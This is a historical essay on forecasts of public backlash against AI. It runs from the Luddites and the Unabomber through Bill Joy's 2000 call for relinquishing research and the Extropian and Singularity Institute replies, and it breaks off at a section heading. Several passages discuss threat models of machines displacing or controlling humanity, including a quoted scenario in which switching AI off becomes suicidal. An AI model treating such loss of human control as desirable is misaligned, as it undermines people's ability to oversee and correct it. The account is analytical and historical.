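# Public backlash against AI: what was predicted from 2000 on, and what happened

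## What counts as a backlash, and who the Luddites were

A public backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is widespread or organised opposition that follows the technology's arrival and aims to stop it, slow it or punish those responsible. Around 2000, a few hundred people who expected machines to equal human intelligence were also wondering how the public would react. Many expected a hostile reaction, and their forecasts included panic, religious opposition, restrictive laws, sabotage and even war. Little of this happened in the next two decades. Since 2022, strikes, campaigns to pause AI development and protests against data centres have been the first real test of those forecasts.

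Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who expect AGI to lead to superintelligence often speak of the singularity, the point at which they expect machines to improve themselves beyond human ability and the future to become hard to predict.

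Three terms help describe public opinion, because a technology can be unpopular for years without anyone acting on it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their opinion of it. A voter may dislike AI and still choose a candidate based on rents and hospitals. Politicisation happens when parties, candidates and governments start to compete over an issue. Polarisation happens when the views of different parties' supporters move further apart. An issue can be politicised without polarisation if the parties compete to promise the same thing.

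English history has a case that keeps these apart. In 1791 a farmer named Patterson, of Wimbledon in Surrey, installed a threshing machine and offered to thresh his neighbours' grain as well. Local labourers, who lived partly by threshing, saw where this led and muttered about burning it. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, counts this as the first recorded threat against a threshing machine, and no record survives of whether anyone lit the fire. That was worry without organisation, so far as anyone knows. Twenty years later the Luddites, textile workers of the Midlands and the North, were breaking machines in disciplined groups. Yet William Cobbett, the best-known radical of the day, told them in an open letter of 1816 that there could be no solid case against machinery, since employers would spend the wages they saved on other labour. Opposition had become organised,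 and the leading critic of the political order still defended the machines. (By 1831 Cobbett had turned against threshing machines.)

### The Luddites of 1811 to 1816

The Luddites claimed to follow a leader who did not exist. Griffin traces their name to a Ned Lud who destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779 and whose name became a Leicestershire byword for a machine-breaker. Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* treats him as a legend, an apprentice with a hammer whom protesters called Captain, General and finally King Ludd.

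The stocking frame, a knitting machine, was some two hundred years old by 1811. That February, framework knitters broke into workshops at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, removed the jack-wires from the frames without smashing anything, and left the wires in local churches. According to Griffin, they would return the wires if the employers paid fair prices, hired men who had served an apprenticeship, stopped using larger frames for shoddy goods known as "cut-ups", and paid in cash instead of in kind. The employers refused. On 11 March magistrates dispersed a crowd of knitters in Nottingham market place. Some of the knitters regrouped at Arnold that night and destroyed about 60 frames.

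They chose their targets carefully. In November a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One attacker died of a gunshot, but the rest got in, wrecked the furniture and every wide frame, and left the standard frames alone. Wide frames let employers replace men with women at lower pay, so the knitters were partly defending a male trade. Early in 1812 the attacks reached Yorkshire, where croppers, who sheared the nap off finished cloth by hand, broke the shearing frames that did the same job. In Lancashire and Cheshire the main target was the power loom.

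Historians mostly explain the Luddites' machine-breaking by wages, skill and control of work. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called it "collective bargaining by riot". Macmillan's *ZOOMING IN*, a textbook account, traces the riots to an act of 1799 that outlawed trade unions and left workers few lawful ways to press an employer. Weavers did petition for help after Parliament repealed the apprenticeship rules for the woollen trades in 1809, once with a supposed 130,000 signatures, but got nothing of substance. Then trade slumped, wages fell and food prices rose sharply. The journalist Brian Merchant, in National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, emphasizes the loss of autonomy, since factory work meant taking orders from a boss.

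Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' letters, went further and told Smithsonian magazine that they "were totally fine with machines", as long as properly trained and decently paid workers ran them and the goods were well made. This fits Nottinghamshire better than the North. Yorkshire croppers faced a machine that did their job, and in Lancashire Griffin finds a broader set of complaints against machinery, mixed with food riots and radical politics. Griffin's overall judgement is still close to Binfield's, in that machine-breakers tended to object to what employers did with a machine, and sometimes broke one merely because they were in dispute with its owner.

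The state answered with force. Officials and leading hosiers in Nottingham offered informers £2,000, with little result, because much of the population sympathised with the frame-breakers. The government sent troops, 14,000 according to *The Luddites are Back* (Bauerlein, 1996). In March 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. The worst violence came afterwards. In April some 2,000 people mobbed a mill near Manchester, and the owner's men fired into the crowd, killing at least three. Soldiers killed at least five more the next day. In Yorkshire two Luddites died attacking William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and others then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. Three men hanged for that murder, and the courts had many others hanged or transported to Australia. Organised machine-breaking in the cloth trades was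 effectively over, though scattered attacks continued until 1816.

In some places, machine-breaking worked for a while. Griffin records that riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny, which spun many threads at once, out of general use there until the late 1780s, and that after attacks in Wiltshire in 1802 most clothiers left the new finishing machines alone for several years. Even in Nottingham, a public meeting in March 1811 condemned the frame-breakers but also resolved to restore the old piece rates. Backlash did not always follow soon after a machine arrived. Threshing machines had been at work in many districts for decades before farm labourers attacked them in the Swing riots of 1830, and the big waves of machine-breaking coincided with economic slumps. A forecaster therefore can't infer much about how people will react in the next depression from their quiet acceptance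 of a machine when it is new.

The word "Luddite" stayed in use after the Luddites' grievances had passed. Griffin describes "Luddite" and "Luddism" as "steeped in scorn", a shorthand for people who refuse new technology without thinking. According to Smithsonian magazine, later unease about a mechanical age led admirers to recast the Luddites as heroic defenders of life before machines. Both mockers and admirers assumed that the Luddites had opposed technology itself. The insult has since come to be used very loosely. Mind Matters' *Anti-Technology Backlash* reprints examples from Merchant, which include newspapers applying it to people who worry about children's internet use and to opponents of fracking.

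### The neo-Luddites and the Unabomber

In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto". Sale describes it in *The Neo-Luddites* as an attempt to give legitimacy to people troubled by modern technology. Glendinning proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies and genetic engineering, which was much more than the framework knitters had asked for.

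Kirkpatrick Sale, an American journalist who had written a history of the Luddites, became the movement's public face. In January 1995 he smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on stage at a magazine's forum. Later that year he debated Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the technology magazine, and each bet $1,000 on whether technology would have saved or wrecked the world by 2020. Bauerlein, who reported on the movement in 1996, thought its members talked more than they acted, apart from the saboteurs of the environmental group Earth First!. Her list of sympathisers included a club devoted to the lead pencil, people who had lost jobs to automation and people with industrial waste in their backyards. A Second Luddite Congress met in a Quaker meeting hall in Ohio in April 1996. Its organiser, Scott Savage, wanted a "nonresistant Luddism" that would change industrial society without confrontation.

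Theodore Kaczynski had by then made that hard to argue. A mathematician living in a cabin in Montana, he mailed or planted homemade bombs from 1978 to 1995. They killed three people and hurt nearly two dozen, according to Time's *The Unabomber* (2013), and investigators code-named him the "Unabomber" because his early targets were universities and airlines. In 1995 he offered to stop if a major newspaper printed his 35,000-word essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and it appeared that September. He argued in it that industrial society destroys people's freedom by making them fit themselves to machinery, and he called for a revolution against technology rather than against any particular government. His brother David read the essay and approached the FBI in January 1996, and agents arrested Kaczynski in April.

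The FBI had shown the essay to Sale, among others. He thought it badly written, but wrote in *The Nation* that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views". Sale smashed only his own props, and the congress he helped to lead rejected violence, but the association stuck. Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress*, which looks back on the congress, describes how hard it was to free the Luddite name from violence. It says Kelly had opened his interview by asking what the Luddites had achieved besides arson and vandalism.

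So in the late 1990s, people who worked on advanced technology had two vivid models of an opponent, an essayist and a murderer who both rejected industrial civilisation. Neither was a skilled worker haggling over piece rates. These models probably influenced the forecasts a good deal. The software engineer Bill Joy quoted Kaczynski's text in his 2000 call to give up dangerous research, and believers in rapid progress used "neo-Luddite" for opponents of nearly every kind. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* has an entry on how to respond to "the neo-Luddites, including the President's Council on Bioethics", a body of scholars that advised the White House.

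### The people who expected a backlash

The Extropy Institute was the organisation of the Extropians, a Californian group named after "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol formerly called Max O'Connor, and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the institute in 1992. Extropians wanted to live indefinitely, copy their minds into computers and settle space. In the early years they were also firmly libertarian. When McClellan (1995) visited them for the *Observer* article *The Tomorrow People*, More proposed private ownership of the oceans and the air as a cure for pollution and accused environmental activists of exaggerating doom for their own ends. McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the mailing list, and the institute barely had enough money to keep going.

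The mailing list mattered more than the membership. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recalls in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that in the mid-1990s the list gave many people their first contact with transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Its regulars included the economist Robin Hanson and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg. Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to serve transhumanists of all political views and partly to escape the reputation for cultishness that some of the earlier gatherings had.

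Some people on these lists cared about AI above everything else. According to the charter of the Singularitarian mailing list (1999), its members aimed to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. The charter barred general debate about the singularity itself so that they could work towards it. Another list, SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), opened in February 2000 for discussion of superintelligent AI and risks to human survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute's purpose was to build what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, an AI designed so that its goals are and remain benevolent.

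In April 2001, when the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was nine months old, a subscriber writing as Arctic Fox pointed the Extropians mailing list to recent SL4 discussions of how people would react to the singularity and how the institute should handle the media. The participants were self-selected enthusiasts, which helped them think about AGI early but made it hard for them to guess how outsiders would see it.

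### Four questions for any forecast

"There will be a backlash" is too vague to be right or wrong. A forecast has to be specific on at least four points before events can count against it.

1. How many people will object? Those who act are always fewer than those who sympathise, and the gap can be wide. Griffin warns that threats and grumbling against machines rarely reached the archives, so that the recorded cases are probably a small part of the hostility. Surveys can now measure the grumbling, but they do not show how many people will turn out for a protest.

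2. For what reasons? Loss of pay, loss of control over one's work, religious objection and fear of extinction lead to different demands. A hosier could have satisfied the knitters of Arnold with better rates and an apprenticeship rule. Nothing short of dismantling industrial society would have satisfied Kaczynski.

3. By what means? Reason's *Man Vs. Machine*, a review of Sale's book on the Luddites, names two ways to halt a technology: get a law passed against it, or break the law through sabotage and terrorism. The English record adds petitions, strikes, threatening letters and hostage jack-wires, and the same people often moved from one to another as each failed.

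4. Along which political lines? Opposition may follow the existing division between parties, cut across it or create a new one. Bostrom noticed in 2005 that religious conservatives on the right and environmentalists and anti-globalists on the left, groups with little else in common, were already joining forces against the genetic modification of humans.

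## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the replies, 2000 to 2001

In March 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, called for scientists to abandon whole lines of research. Sun was a leading maker of the technology behind the web, and Joy had been the main designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and a lead developer of the programming language Java. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that three new technologies might wipe out humanity and that scientists should stop developing the parts that were too dangerous.

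*Wired* was an odd place to publish Joy's essay. According to the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, Kevin Kelly had promised *Wired* readers the previous September that they and everybody else would soon be millionaires. Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay for *The New York Times*, thought it was news mainly because of its author. Warnings about unbridled progress had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

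### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy said his alarm began with a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction. He had also expected computer chips to stop getting faster in about 2010. Then in the summer of 1999 a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy now expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for a robot as intelligent as a human.

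The essay covers genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, which Joy shortened to GNR. Joy argued that the products of all three could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," he wrote. A designed disease could spread by itself, and so could a microscopic machine that consumed living matter, a scenario nanotechnologists called "gray goo".

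Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could let a small group or one deranged person cause destruction on a scale that only states had been able to achieve. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large programmes, but with GNR he thought knowledge alone would be enough. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also argued that these technologies were harder to contain than weapons that governments built in secret laboratories, because companies were developing them for profit.

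Joy also feared that robots could replace humans without anyone intending harm. He quoted Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher, on how better-adapted mammals from the north displaced South America's marsupials after a land bridge let them in. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He thought taxes and laws could delay this, perhaps for a long time, but he expected robots to succeed us in the end.

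Joy considered two other ways to avoid the dangers and rejected both. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might face the same dangers. Technical shields, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, would take too long to build and might attack what they were supposed to protect. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

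Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. As he told it, the country had realised that these weapons were hard to create but would then be easy to copy. Treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. He acknowledged that the United Nations never adopted the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and that the US Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. He thought that checking whether companies had stopped the dangerous research would take inspections like those for biological weapons "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as in laboratories, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

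The precedents are weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. The treaties also covered things that hardly anyone wanted to buy, whereas Moravec's robots would displace people because customers preferred them. Arms control might be a model for stopping someone from making a plague, but it offers little help in stopping a commercially successful product. Joy also never listed what scientists should give up. When Joel Garreau of *The Washington Post* asked how he would personally stop the progression, Joy began to talk about Sun's struggle to innovate ethically, then gave up and said, "I'm trailing off here." In an interview for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he raised the idea of unpublished patents but worried that they might make things worse.

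### "The New Luddite Challenge"

Kurzweil had given Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most was headed "The New Luddite Challenge". Its author supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and asks who would then be in charge.

This account describes two possible outcomes. In the first, machines end up making all the decisions. People let them decide more and more because the results are better, without ever handing over power or having it seized, until running society is too complicated for any human being and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, people stay in control, but a tiny elite commands the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity. A kinder one might keep everyone fed, treated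 for discontent and occupied with wholesome hobbies, with about as much freedom as domestic animals.

Readers of the book had to turn the page to learn that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. Joy began handing the book to friends and watching their faces as they found out. He had no sympathy for Kaczynski, one of whose bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. Still, he wrote that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

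The newspapers made this agreement sound broader. Markoff quoted Joy's sentence only up to "reasoning", leaving out the words that limited his agreement to a single passage. Garreau wrote that Joy agreed "to his horror" with a core argument of the Unabomber, that advanced technology threatens the human species. Joy had endorsed a forecast about dependence on machines, but not a revolution against industrial society. He wrote that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably.

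Some of the Extropians, Californian enthusiasts for rapid progress, saw nothing to be shocked about. "Why must a person who does evil things be wrong about everything?" Robin Hanson asked on their mailing list. In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil again quoted Kaczynski before naming him, this time as an "observer" who argued that the good and bad parts of modern technology depend on one another. Kurzweil agreed with that but thought Kaczynski was wrong about whether the good outweighs the bad.

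### Could anyone enforce it?

Kurzweil agreed with Joy more than the press coverage suggested, and often defended Joy's forecasts in public against people who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to the breadth of Joy's remedy. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it follows from the general trend towards smaller components and many groups are pursuing it with different aims. Banning the whole field, he argued, would drive the work underground, out of reach of ethics and regulation, and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise.

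Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposal by the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, that researchers not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a self-copying machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so that cutting off the server would stop the copying. Kurzweil also called for oversight by regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

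Joy's premise strengthens the argument that a ban would drive research underground. If knowledge alone is enough to build these technologies, the people enforcing a broad ban would have no uranium to track and no large plants to inspect. But the same premise weakens Kurzweil's alternative, because a terrorist will not follow the Foresight Institute's guidelines either. Max More conceded in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse even narrow limits. He concluded that open societies had to develop the technologies first and use them to build defences.

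Much depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that it can. People had once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, yet he estimated the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He granted that computer viruses do not kill, but expected people to respond much more intensely to a deadlier threat. That expectation seems to me the weakest part of his case.

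Joy told Salon he worried that nobody could call back something deadly once it was loose in the environment. A computer's owner, by contrast, can wipe the disk and start again.

Critics also argued that enforcement would require a police state. Hal Finney, another Extropian, complained within days of publication that Joy had ignored the dangers of a universal monitoring system. More wrote that coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Kurzweil did not make the police-state argument in his reply of October 2000, but it later became one of his standard ones. By 2009, according to The New Atlantis (2009), he was saying that only totalitarian governments could enforce relinquishment. Joy had acknowledged, however, that verification would reduce people's privacy somewhat, and Kurzweil's own programme included surveillance. The two men differed over how much monitoring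 a free society could tolerate, but neither specified a limit.

### The cures forgone

More's other objection was that billions of people were ill, hungry or dying, and it would be immoral to limit technologies that might help them. Implants were already restoring hearing and sight. More described ageing and death as a "serial extinction of humanity" that people ignore because the victims die one at a time. Kurzweil asked whether anyone was ready to tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the same methods.

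Joy had not proposed that. He thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he never said where the limit should be, so his critics could reasonably ask what it would rule out. The same discoveries often serve both medicine and weapons, and limiting knowledge is much less precise than limiting products.

More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might win an infinite reward. He said Joy had skewed the comparison in the same way, by weighing extinction against a sacrifice that he treated as small. The analogy is fair, but relinquishment could be justified even if the sacrifice were large. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so cutting the chance of their extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average, roughly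 the number of people who die worldwide in a year. Even if the research were certain to abolish death, a ten-year delay would therefore be worth accepting if it cut the risk by about ten points, before counting any future generations. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more. If that was right, and relinquishment could remove most of the risk, More's objection would fail on his own terms.

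More put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, and thought a partial version would disarm only the responsible. This central disagreement is a question of fact about how states and companies behave. If worldwide relinquishment is impossible, any loss of cures would come from countries that stopped alone. But More also had a disagreement with Joy that facts could not settle. He wrote that even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it might not be the right choice, because mere survival was not enough for him.

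### Protest and regulation as brakes

Joy, Kurzweil and More all wrote as though the choice lay mainly with the people developing technology. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought this was a mistake. Joy had written that society was rushing ahead with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that he could not see the brakes because he was looking only at the technology.

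Brown and Duguid use nuclear power as their example. In the longer version of their reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they quote a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat and light every home. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Antinuclear protests, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties had slowed the industry, along with technical trouble and rival fuels. Genetic engineering was going the same way. It had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a couple of years its supporters had to contend with boycotts and lawmakers.

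Of the replies, Brown and Duguid's comes closest to a forecast of backlash. They expected people to organise against a dangerous technology long before it could destroy anyone. They saw public resistance as part of how a society guides technology, and wanted new institutions to make it useful. Max More, by contrast, treated public fear as an obstacle and complained that Joy was "scaring a public already unreasonably afraid" of some technologies.

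Brown and Duguid's case has two gaps. First, nuclear plants are large, expensive and easy to find. Protesters can stand at the gate, and a regulator can withhold a licence, but Joy feared technologies that would need no plant. Second, Brown and Duguid mostly answered that fear by doubting that these technologies were near. Their argument about biology was better. They pointed out that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they had done with sanitation and health codes.

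The other gap is in their idea of a self-unfulfilling prophecy, a warning that prevents the disaster it describes. In April 2000 they credited Thomas Malthus with helping to prevent famine by predicting that population would outrun food. That is hard to reconcile with their 2001 version, in which they credit better farming and smaller families with averting the famine, and blame Malthus's arithmetic for providing an excuse for the harsh Poor Laws. The absence of a disaster does not by itself show that a warning worked, because the warning may have been wrong from the start.

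They were wrong about machines, at least over the longer run. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. Conversation is now one of the things computers do best. But this mistake does not refute the point about society. If anything, technology that arrives sooner gives institutions less time to respond, which was Joy's complaint.

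### The word "Luddite", and the silence afterwards

Joy expected to be called a Luddite. After several paragraphs about his career, he wrote, "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite." He had noticed a newspaper headline promising vitamin-enriched rice "Unless the Luddites win", and he defended two environmentalist friends against the label in advance. But on 14 March, the day after the magazine went on sale, the Extropians were discussing him under the heading "Luddites are everywhere!" John Clark, who started the thread, called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was astonished only that Joy had written it. Max More joined the thread before he had read the essay.

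Finney, who had read Joy's essay, found it one-sided and vague about the actual dangers, and thought its remedy so outlandish that it was unlikely to be adopted. Hanson called it a sermon that would not convince academics but "might well influence other sorts of people". He compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who mistakes any change in the young for moral collapse. Ken Clements, another subscriber to the list, expected the essay to be "a watershed event". Outside the list, the writer Virginia Postrel subtitled her *Joy, to the World* "A techno-celebrity's childish manifesto". Brown and Duguid stood out by saying plainly that Joy was no Luddite. They observed that it was "easy-and usual" to cast doubters as Luddites.

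Joy's standing got him a hearing. Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, urged a mailing list on politics and technology to take the essay seriously because its author was "not a nut" and had "reputation capital to burn". About 1,000 people crowded into a forum at Stanford University where Joy debated Moravec and other optimists. Salon reported that his call for limits pleased the audience but did not convince his fellow scientists.

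The industry's main response was silence. Joy sent copies to a few hundred of Sun's vice presidents, directors and people of similar rank, and got about 25 replies, all of them supportive. He did not think the rest were silent out of fear, since people at Sun tended to question everything. Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, found Silicon Valley unmoved three weeks after publication. Merkle told her that relinquishment was impossible, and foolish if other countries might develop the technology anyway. Moravec said that people would turn into robots and that this was "both inevitable and desirable". Joy said that there had "not been a broad outpouring of concern within the industry" and that ordinary people seemed "more able to get the point".

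So far as is known, nobody surveyed ordinary people on the question at the time, and nobody seems to have organised them. No campaign for relinquishment followed the essay, and no party took it up. Joy had not really asked for a campaign. He had taken the subject to experts, raising it at two Aspen Institute events and proposing that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. Opponents of genetically modified crops could refuse to buy the food, but a sympathetic reader of Joy's essay who was not a scientist had no petition to sign, no bill to support and no laboratory to picket. The worst dangers were also decades away.

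Joy told Salon that the world was "a very long way from any prospect of any action", because scientists, businesses and governments were content with things as they were. The new Singularity Institute rejected relinquishment in favour of Friendly AI. Joy left Sun in September 2003. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview *Wired* ran soon afterwards, Reiss called the essay "a Cassandra cry".

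## What AI's advocates expected of voters and legislators, 2001 to 2008

The Singularity Institute rejected Joy's proposal partly because of what it expected from the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why in 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length plan for the institute's project. In the policy chapter, he treated public opinion mostly as something that could speed up or slow down the right project, and he expected it to do considerable harm.

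### From panic to unworkable laws

Yudkowsky thought people deal badly with the risk of extinction because they want to escape it altogether. He compared a plan that carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction with one that supposedly offers a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger but otherwise leads to a 90 per cent risk. The second plan is more than four times as deadly, but he feared people would prefer it because it lets them hope for complete safety. He thought relinquishment appealed to people in much the same way.

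He wrote that if much of the public came to disapprove of AI, the most probable cause would be "a technophobic panic reaction". Panic would make politicians much more likely to propose and pass unworkable rules. It would also hurt the people trying to make AI safe, because a public that thought AI was evil would tar Friendly AI "with the same brush". Like Kurzweil, he thought a ban would probably leave the most advanced project in the hands of a fringe group, a rogue state or some other faction that cared less about safety. A ban would also stop academics from spreading the theory of Friendly AI.

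Yudkowsky thought public disapproval of AI would leave less time for safety work, because it would slow AI research but would hardly slow the makers of computer chips. As computers improved, building an AI would take less and less skill, while making one Friendly would take as much as ever. After enough delay a good hacker could build an AI, and eventually somebody might create one by accident. The argument depends on nobody being able to slow the progress of computers too. Yudkowsky dismissed that possibility by inviting anyone who believed in it to rid the planet of nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

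He also thought that public misinformation had a good chance of peaking "at the worst possible time", but he gave no argument for this. The idea is plausible if alarm grows as AI becomes more capable, since the most important decisions would come at about the time alarm peaked. But misinformation may not rise with alarm, because people who use a technology every day may become both more worried and better informed about it.

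Yudkowsky thought opponents of AI would do much less damage if they understood that AIs need not have humanlike minds and warned only of realistic dangers. Such a group might even attack AI researchers instead of AIs, and attack careless projects slightly harder than careful ones. But he thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that one would ever exist, and he had a low opinion of the actual opposition. In a footnote he imagined an AI at DoubleClick, an internet advertising company, refusing on principle to aim cigarette advertisements at people. He predicted that "the Luddites" would be furious about this too, even though critics had complained for years that technology had no conscience.

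Yudkowsky expected bad regulation because every proposal he had heard for a compulsory safety feature required it to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots. He thought such rules assumed that an AI would have a natural urge to dominate, which designers would have to restrain. He believed that designers had already failed if their AI no longer wanted to be Friendly.

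Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could inspect for Friendliness. An inspector could check whether a self-copying nanotechnological device encrypts its blueprint, as one set of guidelines recommended, but not whether programmers had deceived themselves about what they were teaching an AI. He compared a Friendliness law to one requiring modular code, meaning code built from self-contained parts, because programmers who did not grasp the idea would write code that only looked modular. A review board would help when a leading project was less competent than the board, but it would also impose its ideas on the better projects. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers.

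The point about inspection is good, and it applies to any law that tries to specify an AI's motives. Yudkowsky's alternative is weaker, because a brilliant researcher may not care much about safety, or may work for someone who doesn't. He wrote only that he expected and hoped that the projects closest to success would be the ones that took Friendliness seriously.

He thought public opposition could sometimes work. A strong enough backlash might keep human cloning rare, expensive and secretive, which would satisfy opponents who mainly wanted to stop it from becoming common. But with AI, a single success anywhere might be enough to change everything. He therefore recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology one wanted to arrive first and speeding it up. He argued that a research project can use its first donation, while a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it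 has enough votes.

### Fear of enemies in September 2001

Others in the same circle worried more about violent opponents than about bad laws. In April 2001 the mood had still been hopeful. In a message that Arctic Fox quoted to the Extropians mailing list, Adrian Tymes told Yudkowsky that a sudden burst of publicity was a chance to find collaborators. Handling it well might bring a singularity with Friendly AI between about 2005 and 2010, while handling it badly might bring an unfriendly one in 2030 or later. Tymes put the chance of either outcome at a few per cent at best.

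On 19 September, eight days after the attacks on New York and Washington, another subscriber told the list that the singularity was almost impossible to stop. Molloy (2001), in *Protecting The Singularity*, warned against overconfidence. Hardly anyone had heard of the singularity yet, and Molloy expected opposition from "religious fanatics" to grow, along with terrorism, as the news spread. Molloy asked how the world's religious majority would react if even a technologist like Joy wanted to give up research. Molloy wanted the computers, and the financial system that paid for them, to be better protected than the World Trade Center had been.

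Wiik (2001) answered the same claim the next day in *TERRORISM*, writing that the singularity "could easily be made illegal" and illustrating the point with a joke about Congress. In the joke, Yudkowsky brings his congressman a proven plan to house the homeless and make everyone immortal for a few billion dollars, and the congressman asks what is in it for his district. A film-industry lobbyist then notices that the plan resembles the plot of a forthcoming sequel, confiscates the computers and has Yudkowsky arrested under copyright law.

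Molloy reasoned from a general contempt for religion and had no evidence beyond an attack by people with no known quarrel with AI. Wiik's joke contains the more interesting idea that a legislature can block a technology because an established industry asks it to, without any public anger.

### Bill Hibbard's case for a mass movement

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written a book on superintelligent machines, argued that the institute needed the public, which it feared. His attack, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, went to the SL4 list and another list for AGI researchers. It quotes *Creating Friendly AI* on the hopelessness of regulation (section 4.2.1 in the older numbering Hibbard used, 6.2.1 in the later PDF).

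Hibbard agreed that individual researchers would probably make the breakthroughs, and that many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But he expected them to lose control of their ideas. Wealthy organisations would read the published work, hire the researchers or buy the results, and a government might seize the results, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's five-thousand-dollar desktop. Their owners would choose the AIs' goals, which would be profit for a corporation and political and military power for a government. Hibbard thought the most dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

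He concluded that only "a strong public movement driving government regulation" could force these organisations to build AI in the interest of all humans. His models were the consumer, environmental and social justice movements, and the laws they had won against dangerous products and pollution.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that few people want to destroy the world and that the real danger was someone doing it by accident. He thought anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity, and would find it "small and mean" to do anything else. Anyone who tried to build an AI for profit or conquest would lack that understanding and cause a catastrophe, so he described a fight over an AI's values as a fight over "who gets to commit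 suicide".

This answers the worry that a tyrant might get exactly what he asked for, but it is a much weaker reply to Hibbard's main point. If greedy and careless organisations are likely to destroy the world by mistake, that is a reason to restrain them. Yudkowsky therefore had to argue that no government could do so, and he did. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them.

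### Prohibit it, leave it alone or regulate it

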